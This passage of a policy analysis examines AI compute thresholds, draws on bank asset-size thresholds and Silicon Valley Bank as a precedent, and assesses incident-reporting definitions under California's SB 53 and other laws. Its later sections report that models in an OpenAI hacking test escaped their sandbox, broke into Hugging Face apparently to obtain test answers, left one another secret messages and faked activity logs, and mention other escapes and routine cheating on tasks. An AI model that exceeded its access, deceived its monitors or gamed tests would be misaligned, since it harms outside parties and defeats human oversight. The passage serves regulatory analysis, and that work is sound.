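A procedure for revising the threshold has to account for two trends. Reaching a given capability takes less compute over time, so dangerous models fall below the threshold. The largest training runs also grow, so unremarkable models begin to exceed it. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and efficiency triples each year, while the largest runs grow fourfold each year, about the rate Pistillo and colleagues report for 2010 to 2024. After three years, the capability that originally took 10^26 operations needs only 3.7 × 10^24, and the largest run has grown by a factor of 64.

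| Method | As capability gets cheaper | As training runs grow |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated acts | The Commission can lower the threshold | The Commission can raise it |
| California's yearly recommendations | The legislature can lower it, if it acts | The legislature can raise it, if it acts |
| Line relative to the largest model | Misses more dangerous models each year | Adjusts by itself |
| Line tied to a fixed level of capability | Adjusts by itself | Covers more models each year |
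| Expiry date | Forces a decision | Forces a decision |

The EU's method is the most flexible of those in force. Article 51 lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold, including in response to better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If efficiency triples yearly, it grows by a factor of only 1.7 over six months. So far the threshold has stayed at 10^25, although the Commission's research centre has published an outside study of it, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). Heim and Koessler's paper is a separate work with the same title and one author in common.

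But both kinds of drift are happening at once, and the Commission can move the threshold in only one direction at a time. Lowering it to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep up with efficiency would bring in many ordinary models, while raising it to keep the category small would miss more of the efficient ones. Rebuttal and designation matter more here than the power to amend, because together they can correct for models wrongly included and models wrongly left out. But both work case by case, so they will get slower as the number of models grows.

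California reviews its definition every year but has no quick way to change it. If the Department of Technology recommends a new definition on 1 January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that autumn, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Efficiency could triple in the meantime. The legislature may also do nothing, which would leave the threshold at 10^26. The advantage is that elected members decide whom the law covers, which matters to people who distrust an agency with that power. Anthropic's framework would also have an agency conduct the review, with safeguards "against overbroad discretion".

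With a relative threshold, nobody has to choose new numbers. For example, a law could cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while fixed thresholds would cover more each year. This keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but as the threshold rises, the law stops covering models with known dangerous capabilities. If the largest run today takes 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold will be 6.4 × 10^27 after three years, about 1,700 times the compute then needed for a capability that takes 10^26 operations now.

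Setting the threshold relative to the largest training run also makes each developer's duties depend on someone else's run, which may be secret. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations could not tell whether the law would cover it without knowing how much compute its largest rival had used. One enormous run, even a wasteful one, would raise the threshold and release many other developers from their duties.

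Legislators can instead tie the threshold to a fixed level of capability, as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 did with the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Such a rule keeps up with efficiency gains without amendment, and it also covers distilled models. Its coverage keeps growing, though, because almost every new model will eventually match the best of 2024. Developers also lose the certainty of a number they can check before training. Maldonado proposes that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. The center could then raise the level over time, if tests of the relevant capabilities are good enough to support a legal definition.

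An expiry date is the bluntest way to keep a threshold current. A threshold that lapsed after two years would be off by at most a factor of nine at the assumed rate of progress, and the legislature could not ignore the question of what should replace it. But if the legislature failed to agree in time, the law would cover no developers, so companies could escape it by delaying the vote. A drafter could remove that incentive by having the agency's latest recommended threshold take effect if the legislature misses the date.

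## Asset-size thresholds for banks as a precedent

American bank law uses an asset-size threshold to identify banks whose failure could harm the whole financial system, a danger known as systemic risk. Congress set the threshold in 2010 and rewrote it in 2018, and regulators now plan to change it again. In 2008, the collapse of the securities firm Lehman Brothers disrupted markets far beyond its own customers, and the government arranged the sale of some failing banks and propped up others. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress imposed stricter rules on every bank holding company (a parent company that owns one or more banks) with more than $50 billion in total assets. Total assets are everything a company owns or is owed, which for a bank is mostly loans and securities.

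### The $50 billion line

The Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* explains that size is used as a simple, inexpensive proxy for how interconnected and complex a bank is. Size also limits the direct losses a bank can cause, since a bank with $5 billion in assets can't cause $50 billion in direct losses. But size is an imperfect proxy, because a bank that takes insured deposits and lends to local businesses is much less likely to spread financial trouble than one of the same size that borrows overnight from other banks and trades derivatives with them.

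Labonte (2023), in *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, sets out what a holding company originally had to do once it crossed the line. The main requirements were:

- stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the company each estimated its losses in an imagined recession
- a yearly plan showing that it would have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses
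- a "living will" explaining how to wind the company down if it failed
- a monthly test of its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash quickly
- a chief risk officer

A bank with $49 billion in assets faced few of these duties, while one with $51 billion faced all of them. *Over the Line*, a Congressional Research Service report on asset thresholds, calls such jumps "cliff" effects and weighs them against the thresholds' objectivity and transparency.

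### The revision of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and freed banks below $100 billion from nearly all the stricter rules. For banks in between, the Fed could apply individual requirements if doing so would promote financial stability or the bank's own soundness. A bank with $150 billion in assets, for example, had been subject to the rules automatically, but now the Fed had to justify applying them.

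The increase was much larger than needed to keep pace with the economy. US output in current dollars had grown by a little over a third since 2010, so adjusting for that growth would have raised the threshold to about $70 billion. Supporters of the law argued that banks with assets below $250 billion posed less systemic risk and did not need such strict treatment.

The Fed filled in the details in 2019 by sorting large banks into four categories, using other measures of risk alongside size.

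| Category | Which banks | Fed stress test | Company's own stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The eight US banks that the Fed designates as globally systemically important | Every year | Every year |
| II | Over $700 billion in assets, or over $100 billion with more than $75 billion in cross-border activity | Every year | Every year |
| III | Over $250 billion, or over $100 billion with more than $75 billion in non-bank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure | Every year | Every two years |
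| IV | Other banks with $100 billion to $250 billion | Every two years | None |

A bank with $180 billion in assets would normally be in Category IV. If it funded $80 billion of those assets by borrowing in short-term money markets, it would move up to Category III, because short-term lenders can withdraw their money quickly. Northern Trust is in Category II because of its cross-border business, although its assets are far below that category's $700 billion threshold.

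### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its holding company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as those customers deposited the money they had raised. SVB put much of this money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together were roughly 85 percent of SVB's deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March, when its parent had about $212 billion in assets.

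Officials feared runs on other banks, so they used emergency powers to guarantee even the uninsured deposits at SVB and Signature Bank, which failed at the same time. This was strong evidence against the premise of the 2018 law, since SVB was below the $250 billion threshold. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote that the contagion had consequences "not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", as Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reported.

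The Federal Reserve's own review, which Barr led, blamed SVB's managers first, then its supervisors, and then the looser rules. SVB's assets had passed $100 billion in 2020, but the Fed used an average over time, so the bank did not enter Category IV until June 2021. Transition periods then delayed many requirements. Liquidity rules applied from July 2022, and the first Fed stress test would have come in 2024, more than a year after the bank failed.

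Under the old rules, SVB would have had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The review also estimated that SVB would have fallen about 9 percent short of this requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023, which would have forced it to act. By the same estimates, its reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower, because it would have had to count losses on some securities it had not yet sold.

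Under the old rules, these stricter versions applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. They would have applied to SVB only because of its foreign exposure, and the Fed notes that SVB might have kept its foreign business below $10 billion to avoid them.

The old rules would probably not have saved SVB. The liquidity test assumed slower withdrawals than the bank suffered and treated government bonds as safe even when their market value had fallen. Labonte adds that SVB would still have counted as well capitalised after the $1.9 billion reduction. The Fed's 2022 stress test would not have helped much either, because its harshest scenario assumed that interest rates would fall. In its report, the Fed conceded that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), but said they would have made the bank more resilient.

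### Was the threshold or the supervision at fault?

Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who has since succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, argued soon after the failure that the problem was supervision. She said in a speech reported by American Banker that raising capital requirements "simply does not get at this underlying concern". The Fed's review contains ample evidence for this. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors nevertheless rated its liquidity "satisfactory" in August 2022, a month after the bank began failing its own liquidity stress tests. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

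In 2026 the Fed hired an outside firm, Starling, to re-examine the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Bowman announced in September that, according to Starling's first findings, supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, and the 2018 framework did not cause their delay. According to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), Starling blamed a culture in which staff were afraid to act unless they were certain they were right. A second interim report found that staff had in fact taken substantial action but had not resolved the problems, because the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks shared authority.

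Starling's first report offers less new evidence than this suggests. It mainly assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. Bowman had also taken a side before commissioning it. Senators objected, in a letter to Bowman that the Senate Banking Committee posted, that both the Fed's review and a separate one by its inspector general had faulted the 2019 rule. But the law firm Davis Polk reads the inspector general as blaming the rule only for the period when SVB had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

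That exception matters because the threshold also determined how closely the Fed supervised a bank. In July 2018 the Fed raised the asset threshold for supervision by its large-bank team from $50 billion to $100 billion. SVB had passed $50 billion in 2017, and the Fed's review estimates that the change delayed closer supervision by at least three years. About eight people supervised SVB until 2021, when a team of 20 took over. The higher threshold explains part of this delay, but much less of the inaction in 2022, when a full team had already documented the problems.

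Signature and a third bank that failed that spring, First Republic, each had more than $100 billion in assets, but the stricter regime covered neither. Dodd-Frank applied to bank holding companies, and neither bank had one, so changing the dollar threshold would not have brought them under the regime. Zions Bank had eliminated its holding company in 2018 with a federal council's permission, reportedly to avoid the same rules.

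### Scoring banks on five factors

International regulators use a combined score to identify the most important banks. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from many countries, chose five equally weighted factors: size, interconnectedness, substitutability (how hard it would be for others to take over a bank's services), complexity and cross-border activity. For each factor, regulators calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and express it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

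Take an invented bank, Hawthorn, which is fairly small by global standards but holds securities on behalf of many other institutions.

| Factor | Hawthorn's share of the sample total | Basis points | Contribution (one fifth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.5% | 150 | 30 |
| Interconnectedness | 2.0% | 200 | 40 |
| Substitutability | 4.5% | 450 | 90 |
| Complexity | 1.5% | 150 | 30 |
| Cross-border activity | 2.5% | 250 | 50 |
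| Total | | | 240 |

A bank that scores at least 130 is globally systemically important and must hold extra capital, called a surcharge. The surcharge is 1 percent of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk) for scores from 130 to 229, 1.5 percent from 230 to 329, 2 percent from 330 to 429, and more above that. With a score of 240 and $400 billion in risk-weighted assets, Hawthorn needs $6 billion in extra capital. If only size counted, it would score 150 and need $4 billion.

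The score puts eight American banks in Category I. They are the country's six largest plus State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, which are outside the top ten by size but rank high on several of the other factors. A rule based on assets alone would have to cover several less important banks to include those two.

But the surcharge still jumps at the boundaries between buckets. Hawthorn could reduce its substitutability share from 4.5 to 3.9 percent, which would lower its score to 228 and cut its surcharge by $2 billion. A bank that reduced its score from 329 to 240 would save nothing, even though it would have become much less important to the system.

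The Basel score is based on shares, so it doesn't rise if all banks grow together. The Fed also calculates a second score, which replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term funding and multiplies a bank's figures by fixed coefficients. A bank has to hold the higher of the two resulting surcharges. The second score rises as the economy grows, and since late 2019 it has grown 20 percentage points more than the first. Fixed coefficients can make ordinary growth look like added risk, while a score based on shares would not rise if risk increased across the whole industry.

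### Staying below the line, or jumping past it

If banks ignored a threshold, roughly as many would be just below it as just above, with somewhat more below because larger banks are rarer. To separate avoidance from this pattern, the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) used banks' quarterly filings from 2016 to 2023 to compare how banks were distributed around the same dollar amounts before and after the 2019 rule took effect.

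While the $50 billion threshold applied, about 75 percent of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below it. After it was removed, that share fell and the rate at which banks grew past $50 billion roughly doubled. Banks between $80 billion and $120 billion were spread fairly evenly before the change but clustered at around $90 billion afterwards. The effect at $250 billion was weaker.

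The thresholds slowed growth without stopping it. Four banks crossed $100 billion before the new rule and five did so after, too few to support a firm conclusion, especially as pandemic deposits and inflation were making most banks bigger. The cost of crossing may also be modest. Economists Alvero, Ando and Xiao, whose work the Cleveland Fed extended, used earlier bunching below the thresholds to estimate that Dodd-Frank cost a bank just above $50 billion about $4 million a year. The $50 billion threshold itself accounted for $1 million of that, or 0.002 percent of the bank's assets, which was still enough to change some banks' behaviour.

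Other research found that banks avoided crossing lower thresholds. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the Act's thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, reported that banks bunched below $10 billion in assets, where a cap on debit-card fees and further stress tests began. Banks approaching $10 billion also became more likely to buy another bank than similar banks had been before Dodd-Frank, and they paid more and chose bigger targets.

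A threshold meant to restrain large banks can encourage medium-sized ones to become large by merging, if most of the added cost arrives as soon as a bank crosses it. Suppose crossing $10 billion costs a bank $20 million a year, and each extra $1 billion in assets earns it $10 million a year. Growing from $9.5 billion to $10.5 billion would lose the bank $10 million a year overall, so it is better off staying below the threshold. Merging to reach $15 billion would earn it $55 million for the same $20 million cost, a net gain of $35 million a year.

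Avoidance can also harm the people a law is meant to help. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators assess how well banks serve poorer areas, and a 1995 reform created separate assessments for banks above and below $250 million in assets. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) compared banks near that threshold with others, before and after the reform. Those near it held back their growth and rejected more loan applications from low- and moderate-income areas, and other banks did not make up for the lost lending.

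### Designating companies one at a time

Dodd-Frank also let a council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, place nonbank financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision. The council first had to find that a company's failure or activities could threaten financial stability. It designated the insurers AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife and the lender GE Capital.

MetLife sued, and a federal court struck down its designation in 2016. The court held that the council had departed from its own guidance, in which it had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, and that it should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The Trump administration did not pursue an appeal. The council later withdrew the other three designations, in some cases after the company had shrunk or changed its business, and no company is designated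 now.

According to Labonte, the Fed had not finished writing the stricter rules for these companies by the time the last of them left. The prospect of regulation may still have encouraged some of them to shrink. But designation was a slow way to correct under-inclusion and was hard to defend in court, even for a council with staff from all the main financial regulators.

### New thresholds in 2025 and 2026

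After the failures of 2023, regulators proposed extending several rules to all banks with more than $100 billion in assets. By 2026 policy was moving the other way. In March the Fed proposed changes to its second score for the largest banks. The proposal would divide the score's coefficients by 1.2 to remove the drift since 2019, then adjust them every year for growth and inflation (PolicyRisk, 2026). It would also average some indicators over time. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), this is meant to reduce cliff effects and temporary distortions, such as those caused by unusual figures on a bank's reporting date. The Fed had not finalised the changes by the end of November.

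The asset thresholds are likely to rise as well. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in June that banks hoped regulators would tie them to economic growth. In October, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Fed planned to raise the sizes at which tougher standards start. Bowman has since told Congress that the Fed is drafting a proposal to adjust its own fixed-dollar thresholds every five years for inflation and growth, according to *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026). If the economy grew by 5 percent a year in current dollars, the first adjustment would raise a $100 billion threshold to about $128 billion. The automatic threshold of $250 billion is set by statute, so only Congress can change it. A House bill, H.R. 6553, would require adjustments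 tied to GDP every five years, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers will probably stay just below thresholds too. A bank's size depends partly on its customers' deposits, while a developer chooses the size of a training run, so stopping a run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations should be easier than keeping a bank's assets at $95 billion. Staying below the threshold may also do less for safety in AI than in banking. A bank that limits its growth would cause smaller losses if it failed, which is partly what the law is for, but a developer that makes up for a smaller run with better methods can produce an equally dangerous model that the law doesn't cover.

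This avoidance would be hard to detect statistically. The Cleveland Fed left the $700 billion threshold out of its analysis because only six banks were near it. There may be no more than six AI developers near 10^26 operations, and unlike banks, they don't file quarterly figures.

SB 53 has a lag much like the one that delayed SVB's entry into Category IV, because the law's upper tier depends on revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not have to publish a safety framework until 2028. Legislators could avoid this delay by also counting projected revenue, or by dropping the waiting period for companies that grow unusually fast.

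Thresholds for AI will go out of date, as the $50 billion threshold for banks did, but indexing works better for banks than for AI. Inflation and growth push up all banks' assets, and official statistics measure by how much. There is no such statistic for the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability, and that amount falls while the largest training runs grow.

Bank thresholds have also changed for political reasons, and the changes affected even companies that stayed above them. A Fed official told the inspector general that the board had taken the 2018 law as a message to reduce the burden of regulation and supervision. If California raised its compute threshold, officials might similarly become more reluctant to enforce the law against developers it still covered.

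A combined score could help identify AI models that are important for reasons other than their training compute, as the Basel score did with State Street. It could weigh compute, test results, number of users and use in critical infrastructure. But the Basel method requires comparable figures from every large bank to calculate each one's share. An AI version would require the same from every large developer, including those in other countries, and regulators would have to defend the weights they chose.

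Banks report their total assets under common accounting rules, and auditors check the accounts. Compute totals have no equivalent rules or audits, and the European Commission accepts estimates off by as much as 30 percent. If bank regulators allowed the same margin, a bank reporting $80 billion might really have $104 billion and be above the threshold.

Bank regulators can also learn from a long record of failures. Two government watchdogs had identified rapid growth as a leading predictor of bank failure a decade before SVB collapsed, but the Fed did not treat SVB's growth as a reason for closer scrutiny. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they cannot yet learn from past cases whether compute, revenue or anything else predicts one. For now, they have to base their thresholds largely on theory and test results.

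## Defining catastrophic harm and reportable incidents

AI regulators could start building such a record by collecting reports of accidents and near misses, but lawmakers first have to define which events developers must report. California, New York and Illinois use the term "critical safety incident", and the EU uses "serious incident". California's definition had its first major test in July 2026, when models under internal test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. State officials said the event fell below the reporting threshold.

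### How big a catastrophe has to be

SB 53's incident definition depends on another term, "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's copy of the statute, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and it must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

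- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

These numbers look more negotiated than measured. In July 2025, the bill still set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 had used "mass casualties", without a number, and $500 million in damage.

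Casualties and property damage are measured separately, so an attack that kills 50 people and destroys $900 million of property falls just short of both thresholds. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough, but the statute doesn't define "serious injury". Property can be intangible, so it includes things like stolen designs, whose value is open to argument. According to another California State Assembly analysis, a fall in a company's share value doesn't count.

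Whether harm qualifies as catastrophic also depends on what counts as one incident, and the statute has no rule for grouping events. Suppose a model working alone steals $20 million from each of 60 companies over a year. The total is $1.2 billion, but a developer could call it 60 incidents. If the model instead released one piece of malicious software that cost 10,000 companies $150,000 each, most people would probably call that a single incident with $1.5 billion in losses.

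The list of routes leaves out some disasters. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is supervising the model, so the cyberattack route doesn't apply, no matter how many people are hurt. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

### Measuring the risk beforehand

"Foreseeable" limits the definition to risks that a developer could reasonably anticipate, and "material" leaves out risks too small to matter. The statute does not assign a probability to either word.

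Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon that could kill more than 50 people. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without a particular model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with it. The expected number of attacks rises from 0.002 a year to 0.02, so the model adds about one attack every 56 years. If only two groups a year try, it adds about one every 556 years. The model's contribution is the same in both cases, since nine in ten of the successful attacks would have failed without it. But a developer might call the first risk material and the second negligible, and the statute provides no way to tell whether that is right.

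A developer can test how much its model helps people with parts of an attack, but it can't count the groups that will attempt one. Helping someone pass a laboratory exercise is also very different from helping them carry out an attack. For a model that evades control, there are no past disasters from which to estimate the risk.

The calculation also needs a baseline. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a rival's chatbot. This seems sensible, because otherwise each developer could excuse its model by citing the others.

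Large developers make these judgements first and set their own capability thresholds, so two developers could reach different conclusions about similar models without either breaking the law.

### What developers have to report

SB 53 requires a report of any of four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
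- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

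One injury is enough to trigger the weights and loss-of-control provisions, so the figure of 50 victims matters less here than it first appears. But if a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The part of the act on employees who report dangers has a separate definition that also counts property damage after such a theft. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) quotes that wider definition, but the definition doesn't govern the developer's own duty to report.

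The catastrophe provision leaves a gap because a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable. A developer could argue that a disaster nobody foresaw was not the materialisation of such a risk, even though a government would most want to hear about disasters of that kind.

The EU's definition has a lower bar for severity, but it also mostly requires harm to have happened already. The table compares the rules.

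| Law or bill | What must have happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | One of the four kinds of incident above | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; 72 hours in New York |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the EU's code of practice |
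| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | An event, such as a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | One of four triggers, three of which require no harm | 72 hours |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three states define the term identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, is the source for the federal figures and adds that an earlier federal draft would have allowed 15 days.

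California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and that date can be hard to determine. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A slow investigation can therefore delay both discovery and the start of the reporting period.

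### Why the Hugging Face breach was not reportable

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with its usual safety filters switched off. The models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test, although nobody had told them to attack another company. About 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

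At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. People have since offered three explanations, and the statute supports some better than others.

The models may have been too small to trigger the reporting duty, which covers only incidents involving frontier models. If each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI owed no report, whatever the models did. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that no frontier company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed, which could refer to compute, although Mission Local took it to mean the level of threat. Outsiders can't rule out this explanation without OpenAI's training compute totals. But the emergency office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable",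 which suggests the office was considering the kind of incident, not the size of the models.

The second explanation is that the models were still being tested. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and only from its deception provision. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, so KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation is too broad. The duty to report also doesn't depend on a model's release. The statute requires the state's reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use of a model, which would make no sense if internal incidents were exempt. A model partway through training might still not be covered, because the definition requires that a model "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and an unfinished model may not have reached that total.

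The remaining explanation, severity, is the best one. Nobody died or suffered a known injury, so the weights and loss-of-control provisions did not apply. The damage was far below $1 billion, so the catastrophe provision did not apply either. Only the deception provision could have required a report, and whether it did is less clear than Snow's answer suggests.

Arnold and Llerena examined that provision in July. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. In late August, after the hearing, the research non-profit METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a very clear example of deceiving a developer's monitoring.

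The dispute then comes down to whether the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy. Almost every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and a breach with little financial damage falls far short of mass injury. A lawyer for the state could respond that the models had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Those are two of the three routes to catastrophe in the statute, and only harm on the required scale was missing. The statute also doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the increase in risk. The increase looks material compared with what OpenAI believed about its models in June, but if the baseline is what the models could already do, the breach may only have revealed an existing risk.

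The state's reading is defensible, but a court could reasonably have rejected it. In practice, a developer that applies this test to itself can nearly always find a reason not to report.

California's own review also suggests that the definition is part of the problem. The governor's announcement of the state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside platforms. It recommends expanding incident reporting, along with independent testing during training and development. The state would have little reason to expand the reporting duty if the only problem were that a company had ignored it. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report from the same month, also says California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

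A report might not have revealed much in any case. It has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The public can't obtain it through a records request, and the state publishes only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027. The state's reporting portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, also takes confidential reports from the public. Hugging Face could have filed one itself, but officials are only required to review reports from developers.

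### The same facts under other definitions

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and required neither injury nor deception. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about severity.

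In the EU, the result depends on what the models took. KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether they had obtained data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. If the models took personal data, the Commission could argue that the breach infringed data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The EU's code of practice fits better, because signatories such as OpenAI promise an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue for leaving out at least the unreleased model. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the lack of injury would not have mattered for three of the four triggers.

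OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has proposed an amendment to the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the amendment would extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI describes these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

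The Hugging Face breach fits this wording almost perfectly, and the word "could" extends it to near misses. The wording also improves on the deception provision because nobody would have to decide whether a model meant to deceive anyone or how much it had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

But the amendment's wording fits some of OpenAI's other incidents poorly. The day before it took responsibility for the breach, the company disclosed that a different pre-release model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The amendment wouldn't cover that post if it exposed no confidential information. Mission Local also mentions a German website that OpenAI's agents hijacked in May. Hijacking a website means getting past its security, but it doesn't necessarily expose confidential information. A model that deceived only OpenAI would also fall outside the amended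 law, unless the existing provision covered it. And the state won't learn about incidents from monitoring unless the amended law also requires developers to report what they find.

Arnold and Llerena would change the test more thoroughly. They argue that a report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but the current definition depends on facts that often take an investigation to establish, such as whether an incident involved deception or showed increased risk. They would have developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. A developer could first send a brief notice, then a full account once it has dealt with the problem, and an agency could refine the categories by regulation.

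A duty to report every surprising act by a model would overwhelm a state office with trivial cases, since METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest test tasks. Arnold and Llerena answer that reports can be periodic and take little effort, and that developers can stop reporting a kind of event once people understand it. That seems workable for a handful of developers, provided someone in the office can tell which reports matter.

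### Harm without a single incident

All of these definitions require an event. Gomez and colleagues argue that they therefore miss harms that build up slowly across a large population. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would count as a catastrophe, and the problem has no start date. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition.

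One eight-step test determines which incidents need an international response. Applied to ten real or alleged cases, it marked five for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, and it discarded three. It escalates some events before any harm occurs, including theft of weights and loss of developer control, so it would presumably have escalated the Hugging Face breach.

It also groups incidents that share a root cause, an idea taken from the EU's rules on computer failures at financial companies. Grouping mattered for the sexualised images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, because each image alone would have scored too low. It would also help with fast events, such as a model's escape from a test environment. One escape may look like bad luck, but several at the same company within three months suggest a problem with how the company contains its models.

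The evidence for the eight-step test is thin. It comes from only ten cases, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged them differently. The test escalates a case on severity only if it reaches at least level 4 out of 5, but neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category on the test's numerical scale. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The decision to escalate them therefore rested more on judgement than on the scores.

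For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, borrowed from finance. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month, so it doesn't treat each theft as an emergency. It tracks the losses against a normal level and raises the alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI, developers would agree on categories of harm, continuously measure the rate of each, and report when a rate jumps, keeps rising or crosses a limit.

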